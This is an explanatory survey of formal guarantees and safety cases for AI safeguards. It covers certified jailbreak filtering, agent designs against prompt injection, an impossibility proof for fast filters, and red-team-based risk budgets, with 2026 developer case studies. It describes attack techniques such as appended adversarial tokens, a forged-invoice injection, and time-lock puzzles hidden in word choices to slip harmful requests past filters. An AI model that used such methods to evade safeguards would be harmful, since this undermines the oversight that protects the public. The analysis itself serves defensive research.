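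Murray then altered the models as a dishonest supplier might, adding very large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind. The digit model's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them falsely. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent, were false. The attacker had in effect moved before the certifier ran. Murray also built a certifier that allows for rounding and rejects all the certificates that the search had refuted. It certifies only slightly fewer images on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where the loss is larger but measuring the model's rounding errors before deployment recovers most of it.

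### A certificate for prompts

An attacker can type anything into a language model, so a limit on distance makes little sense. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the number of tokens an attacker can add. A common attack at the time appended apparent nonsense to a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards.

Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the attacker has appended at most *d* tokens, one of the versions is the original request. The procedure therefore blocks every such attack on a request that the filter would have caught by itself. Averaged over harmful requests *P*, with α for the added text and |α| for its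 length in tokens,

$$\operatorname{E}\big[\text{blocked}(P+\alpha)\big]\;\ge\;\operatorname{E}\big[\text{flagged}(P)\big]\qquad\text{for every }|\alpha|\le d$$

Testers can measure the certified detection rate by running the filter on harmful requests that have not been modified by an attack. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92 percent of 520 such requests, and a small classifier trained for the purpose flagged all 120 in its test set. Without the erasure procedure, a 20-token attack got every harmful request past the small classifier. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version accepted 97 percent of harmless prompts and the small classifier version accepted 98 percent.

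The guarantee requires much more computation if the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt instead of adding them at the end, because the procedure has to check every way of deleting up to *d* tokens. A 50-token prompt has about 18 million versions with up to six tokens missing. With the small classifier, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six.

The theorem applies only when an attacker starts with a request the filter already catches and adds a few tokens to it. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it, puts it in a cipher or surrounds it with a long story. The jailbreak families that Peng and colleagues used to test rapid response mostly work in these ways. An attacker can also pick one of the 8 percent of requests that the Llama 2 filter misses. Kumar and colleagues' "100 percent" therefore doesn't extend to jailbreaks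 in general.

### Guarantees from an agent's design

Some designers of AI agents limit what an agent can do with untrusted text instead of trying to recognize malicious text. One example is CaMeL, from 2025, which Nasr and colleagues left out of their tests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL as having one language model that sees only trusted instructions and a second that handles untrusted data. A program called an interpreter runs the plan and enforces rules about where each piece of data may go.

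The guarantee covers every text an outsider could write, rather than only changes within a certain radius or number of tokens. It holds even if the second model treats everything it reads as true, because that model can't add steps to the plan. But the guarantee limits only which actions the agent can take, and doesn't ensure that its answers are correct. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email, and the invoice is a forgery with the attacker's account number. The agent could follow its plan exactly and still pay the attacker, unless a rule restricts who can receive money. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues more generally that a model that acts on data must let the data influence what it does, so separating instructions from data can't stop every prompt injection.

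As a result, the agent can't carry out a request such as "do whatever Maria's email asks." *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system meant to recover some of this lost ability. FIDES labels each piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and can hide untrusted pieces from the planning model until it needs them. On AgentDojo, this increased the range of tasks an agent could complete securely.

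Researchers have begun to check such guarantees by computer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof of noninterference, which roughly means that untrusted inputs can't affect trusted results. One version of the theorem holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The researchers also verified the program that runs the agent, so the proof applies to the actual software, not just to a simplified model.

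*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that noninterference is too strict, because a useful agent has to let emails and web pages influence what it does. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak. This tests whether injections add danger, not whether the plan was safe to begin with.

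One way to satisfy this definition is to permanently remove every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that this works for every plan, under two assumptions about the model: each injection causes a single action, and the occasions on which the model follows an injection are fixed in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an injection that works through a series of actions, or a model for which following an injection depends on what has happened so far. The rule also severely limits what the agent can do, since an agent that loses its email tool after opening a web page can't look something up and then send the answer to a colleague.

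### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no filter that runs much faster than the model it guards can be guaranteed to catch every harmful prompt for every model. This matters to a company that can't restrict what its model does and might rely on a filter instead. Filters usually are much faster than the models they guard, and a company that had an equally capable filter it trusted would have little reason to use the untrusted model.

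The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to solve, even with many processors. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, then encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request in the arbitrary word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers both, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let the attack through or block harmless prompts too.

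Roughly, the theorem is that some model can be attacked in a way that every sufficiently fast filter fails to stop. This holds even if the filter's designer knows how the attack works, so moving last doesn't help. The result depends on the standard but unproven assumption that nobody can solve such puzzles much faster. Ball and colleagues extend it to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. They also show that a model that cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key can defeat any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one slower than the model.

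The theorem shows that there are models no fast filter can guard. Ball and colleagues built these models for the proof and acknowledge that the models' behavior is contrived, so the result doesn't show that filters fail on the models companies use today. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, as with a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that stole more than $60 million. Jailbreaks that use ciphers are a milder version of the same idea, since a large model may be able to read a code that a small filter can't. The theorem rules out a proof that a fast filter works regardless of the model behind it, so any guarantee for a fast filter has to include an assumption about the model.

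A similar theorem applies to filters that read the model's answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it holds only when judging whether an answer is harmful is very hard, as it might be for a long business plan with a concealed purpose. When the test is simple, such as whether the answer contains a particular password word for word, a short program can apply it without error. The theorems concern filters that work from outside the model. The probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers reads the model's internal activity, so the theorem about prompts doesn't rule it out, but there is no proof that it works.

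## Safety cases built on safeguards

No certificate covers everything people can type into a hosted language model, so a developer arguing that one is safe to offer has to combine red-team results, estimates of what attackers would do, and its own promises about how it will respond when a safeguard fails. A safety case lays out this argument so that others can check each part.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant has enough knowledge to help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer guards against misuse with refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily patches. The safety case covers only "novices," people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

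### From one claim to many

The top claim is that the protected assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm. Nobody can test this directly, since the developer can't wait for catastrophes to happen. Clymer and colleagues therefore divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence or expert judgment. The table simplifies their main branches and adds the assumption about the order of moves behind each one.

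| Claim | Evidence | Assumption about the order of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Only one route to harm matters | Experts' reading of capability tests | None |
| Red teamers are at least as capable as the attackers | Hiring, pay, access and information | The red team finds what attackers would find, and finds it first |
| The developer updates its models every 24 hours | Description of the patching process | Attackers get only a few useful answers from each jailbreak |
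| The developer corrects rising risk within a month | Written policy | The developer can reply before the harm occurs |
| Risk would stay under the limit for over a month if all safeguards suddenly failed | Simulation | Attackers still need time after the failure |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments | The developer doesn't switch off its own defense |

The top claim needs all of these. If one fails, the assistant might still be safe, but the argument no longer shows it.

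### The red-team evaluation

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents each stage of the dangerous project. The people who build the safeguards don't see the requests, so they can't tune the defense to the test. Red teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. The result for each red teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting around the safeguards.

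The developer doesn't enforce account bans during the test because they would interrupt it. Instead, it tells red teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

Daily patching needs a similar adjustment, because a red teamer who found a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the next patch. In the example, experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, because the rest of the day goes to other work on the project. The developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

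This rule lets the defender respond after every three answers, which is realistic only if attackers can't stockpile answers. An attacker who knew in advance what to ask could collect 90 answers on the first day and use them over the following month. The rule is safer if later questions depend on how earlier steps turned out.

Clymer and colleagues choose the red team's incentives carefully. Contractors get a flat wage and a bonus for success, and own no shares in the company. Members of the public can also take part, but are paid only for requests they fulfill. Everyone has at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would, and can use the internet, other AI models and jailbreaks bought on black markets.

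The claim is that red teamers are more capable on average than individual novices. That comparison is right if every attacker works alone, but if attackers share what they find, they can all do what the best of them can. Red-team results also depend heavily on who takes part, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and what tools the model can use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier paper by Clymer and other colleagues, accepts that red teams will always miss something. It recommends leaving a margin of safety, for instance by showing that a model fails even at easier versions of a dangerous task.

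### From effort to expected harm

Suppose the red team needs 60 days to get 90 answers. Whether that is enough protection depends on how long attackers will persist and how much the answers help them. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to estimate how much more harm would occur with the assistant than without it.

Let *n* be the number of attempts a year and *H* the average harm from a successful one. Let *g*(*t*) describe how attempts are distributed by the time *t* that people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the probability that an attempt of that length succeeds. The expected harm per year is

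$$R=nH\int_0^{\infty}p(t)\,g(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates *R* without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with the protected one. The uplift is the last of these minus the first. Experts estimate most of the inputs, and the red team's curve supplies the effect of the safeguards. If a novice can use *Q* answers a day and needs time *J*(*r*) to get *r* answers past the safeguards, then

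$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+J(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

With safeguards, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer. At three useful answers a day, getting 90 answers takes 30 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the same progress takes 90 days.

In an invented example, safeguards triple the time each stage takes. An attacker with an unprotected assistant has a 3 percent chance of success in two months and no chance in ten days.

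| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unprotected | Success with it protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 20% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

With ten attempts a year and 30 units of harm per success, expected harm is 2.1 units a year without the assistant, 14.1 with it unprotected and 2.7 with it protected. The unprotected assistant adds 12 units a year, and the safeguards cut this to 0.6. Much of the reduction comes from people who would give up before they got far enough.

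Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one to err toward overstating risk. The model assumes, for example, that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the assistant helps only by saving time. They also call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs. No red team can check the number of attempts or the harm from each, and doubling either one doubles the model's risk estimate. If the developer is too cautious with every input, the model will rate safe systems as dangerous.

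### A budget for failures

The estimate of 0.6 units is for a year in which the safeguards never fail. If the developer's limit is 2 units and we leave out the 0.6 for simplicity, two month-long failures in a year use up the limit, because each adds 1 unit at a rate of 12 units a year. If each failure lasts one day, it takes about 60 failures to reach it.

Now put the 0.6 back. If *U*₀ is the yearly uplift without safeguards, *U*₁ the uplift when they work and *L* the limit, the largest share of the year that the safeguards can be down is

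$$s=\frac{L-U_1}{U_0-U_1}=\frac{2-0.6}{12-0.6}\approx 12\%$$

or about 45 days. A second month-long failure would now break the limit. In the exposure-window model, this means that attackers must take at least seven times as long to find each bypass as the developer takes to notice and fix it. A developer who needs a day for that can tolerate a new bypass every eight days or so. One who needs a month can tolerate one about every eight months.

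This budget counts each failure in proportion to how long it lasts. Clymer and colleagues use a more detailed simulation, in which attempts start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Attackers don't instantly reach the point they would have reached without safeguards. In the example above, someone who has spent three months on an attempt with safeguards in place has made as much progress as they would have made in one month without them, which gives them a 1 percent chance of success. After one more month, this time without safeguards, they have made two months' worth of progress and have a 3 percent chance.

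In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the yearly rate of harm takes three months to cross the limit. A developer that responds within one month can act before then, even if no fix exists, by restricting access to the assistant. For this kind of harm, the developer moves last. But the three months come from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one month as an arbitrary stand-in for a real developer's response time. A real safety case would have to show that the developer's actual response time is shorter than the actual delay before harm.

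### Testing the premises

The invented budget shows how much depends on the details of a failure.

| What happens | Added harm |
|---|---|
| The developer notices at once and takes a month to fix it | 1 unit |
| The developer notices after three months and takes another to fix it | 4 units |
| The jailbreak spreads online for a month and triples the number of attempts | 3 units |
| The jailbreak works for one day, but everyone planning an attempt that year saves all the answers they need | Up to 12 units |

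Attackers who share a bypass can all succeed at about the same time. The timing alone doesn't change expected harm, since ten successes in one week count the same as ten spread over a year. But the simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, which seems doubtful if the jailbreak is easy to use. Clymer and colleagues try to limit sharing by having the developer watch the internet, pay for reports of jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. These measures work best on public jailbreaks.

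A bypass that its finder keeps private is harder to deal with, because the developer's month to respond starts only when it identifies the risk. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the red team working for as long as the assistant is on offer, so that it has months to find whatever an attacker might. This is reasonable for lone novices, because if capable, well-paid people have searched for months without success, few amateurs are likely to do better. A failed search is much weaker evidence about what a professional group could find, but the safety case doesn't cover such groups.

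AI tools could make novices better at attacking than the red team expected. If these tools cut the time needed to get past the safeguards to a tenth, 90 answers in the example would take 36 days instead of 90, and the protected assistant would add about 9 units a year, most of the way back to 12. Clymer and colleagues let red teamers use other AI models, so continuous testing should reveal the change if the red team adopts new tools as early as attackers do. Because a newer attacking model changed the results for Gemini so much, the red team's tools need updating as often as the safeguards do.

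Clymer and colleagues leave open the problem of attacks in which a few requests, or one brief success, cause all the harm. Their model assumes that an attempt takes at least two weeks, and they acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards fast enough against quicker attacks. Measures outside the model can still help. For example, repairing software flaws faster reduces what an attacker can do with a successful answer, which can appear in the uplift model as a lower *H* or *p*.

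### Other ways to build the argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't provide dangerous help even to someone who gets past every safeguard. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help and argues that safeguards prevent it from doing so. The order of moves hardly matters to an inability case, because an attacker gains little from a successful jailbreak. The case can still fail later if someone finds a way to get more out of the same model. *Safety Cases* therefore suggests that developers either leave a margin or watch for such methods, and notes that watching helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

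For control cases, Google DeepMind gives the red team advantages that real attackers wouldn't have, such as full knowledge of the safeguards and loosened thresholds. Clymer and colleagues also want red teamers to have at least as much information as attackers, but rely more on the red teamers' skill and pay. Giving a small team extra advantages is sensible because thousands of outsiders may together discover what the developer could tell ten testers. As with white-box testing, a failed attack is strong evidence that the safeguards work, but a successful attack may depend on something an outsider would never have learned. Google DeepMind says that connecting red-team results to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model is one attempt to make that connection, but it requires many uncertain inputs.

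The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* is less specific about method. It sets out five steps: state what the safeguards have to achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan how to keep assessing them after release, and justify the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues follow these steps in their example. The fourth step matters most for the order of moves, because more people look for a bypass after release, and even thorough evidence from the first three steps may cover only the attackers the developer hired.

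In other industries, companies usually write a safety case before deployment and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that would help AI developers keep theirs up to date. It adopts a practice from self-driving cars in which measurable indicators are attached to individual claims. If an indicator passes its limit, the developer knows which claims to review. For the safety case above, useful indicators would include the days needed to fix each jailbreak, the number of people actively testing, and the share of traffic that passes through the filters. These can show that a premise about the developer's own behavior is no longer true, but they can't measure a breach that nobody has noticed.

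### What developers claimed in 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star." It is mainly about training, but the description also fits safety cases about misuse. Developers publish parts of the argument, but they seldom give numbers for the risk itself.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) probably contains the fullest public argument about misuse. Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible." It made an inability argument for less capable models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which it said would add little risk even if attackers had full access. For stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, it relied on safeguards and on being able to respond in time.

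Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact, and much less about jailbreaks that work only briefly. Clymer and colleagues' example makes the same assumption about move order. Anthropic said it wasn't sure of this assumption, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It argued that the filters would still reduce risk in that case, but it was less confident about how much.

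Anthropic had earlier predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less." In the invented budget, safeguards that are down 10 to 20 percent of the time add 1.7 to 2.9 units a year, a range that includes the limit of 2. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to make the model less useful, and an attacker who needs months of help can't do much with an occasional day. But it shows that we can't judge whether an estimate like Anthropic's is low enough without also estimating the risk without safeguards.

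As of February, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025. It had learned of private ones from outside testers and from its bounty program, which paid up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak and averaged more than 100 active participants a month. It had fixed all but the latest of these, but they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped." Anthropic didn't say how long the fixes took, so readers can't compare them with the 24 hours or the month in Clymer and colleagues' example.

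Anthropic was also doing less to detect jailbreaks in use. In May 2025, it planned to find them by running more powerful classifiers on past conversations. The February report says it gave this lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. Anthropic therefore relied more on the bounty program and on contractors who search online forums and black markets. Neither is likely to find a jailbreak that one attacker discovers and never shares. Anthropic's main answer was that even extensive red teaming turned up few universal jailbreaks, and that fixing those often fixes related vulnerabilities. This is evidence about how hard it is for an attacker to find a jailbreak, but it doesn't show how soon Anthropic would notice one that was kept private.

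In the clearest failure, which involved no jailbreak, a setting meant for internal use turned off Anthropic's biological weapons filters, both the blocking and the logging, on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report*. About 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had hired and screened, had 133 million exchanges with models on those platforms. Anthropic thought that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

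The February report came out during those eleven months. Its public version lists the people who could use the models without filters: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, cleared users of a government product, and a few hundred others. It doesn't mention the contractors, although Anthropic redacted parts of that section. The report also describes regular checks that the filters block the same content on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's services, but it doesn't list the feedback platforms among the services checked. Anthropic wrote that it would treat any period with the filters down as worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected the filters to be down only rarely.

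Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people sent during the period. According to Constantin, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. This is some evidence that few people misused the access, provided the model missed little, but the search came too late to stop anyone who did. In the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, the claim that safeguards stay in place has the weakest evidence, which consists of the developer's commitments and a judgment that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. In this case, the developer itself switched them off. Tracking the share of traffic that passed through the filters could have exposed the gap within days, provided the count included the feedback platforms.

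Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* notes that no outsider had reviewed the August report at the request of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request such a review. Outside reviewers might not have found the missing filters either, but checking whether a safeguard covers all traffic is easier than judging how robust it is.

The last resort in Clymer and colleagues' plan is to restrict access, and Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had government, private and internal teams attack its safeguards for thousands of hours, and none found a universal jailbreak. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on the model over a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Access returned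 on July 1. According to The Decoder, a new filter blocks the requests at issue but also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model almost immediately and retrain a filter in under a month. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so unprompted, since the government forced the decision. Shutting down also harms paying customers, so a developer might wait longer than its policy allows if the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

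Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, to make such evidence easier to compare. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can obtain it. Anthropic can raise the rating if no fix is likely soon. In a failure budget, a rating like this could determine how much of the limit a jailbreak uses up each day, so that a narrow jailbreak would use up less than a universal one. The developer would still need to estimate how long the jailbreak had been working, which the scale doesn't measure.

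Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These cases show that the company can sometimes respond before an attacker has finished, but not how often, because nobody knows how many operations it missed.

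Responding to a bypass in time is likely to be hardest with cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards as a result. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An attacker who got past the safeguards might need the model for only a few hours, and could keep using the flaws it found after losing access. Even a day to respond would then be too long, so a safety case for such a model has to rest mainly on how hard the first bypass is to find.
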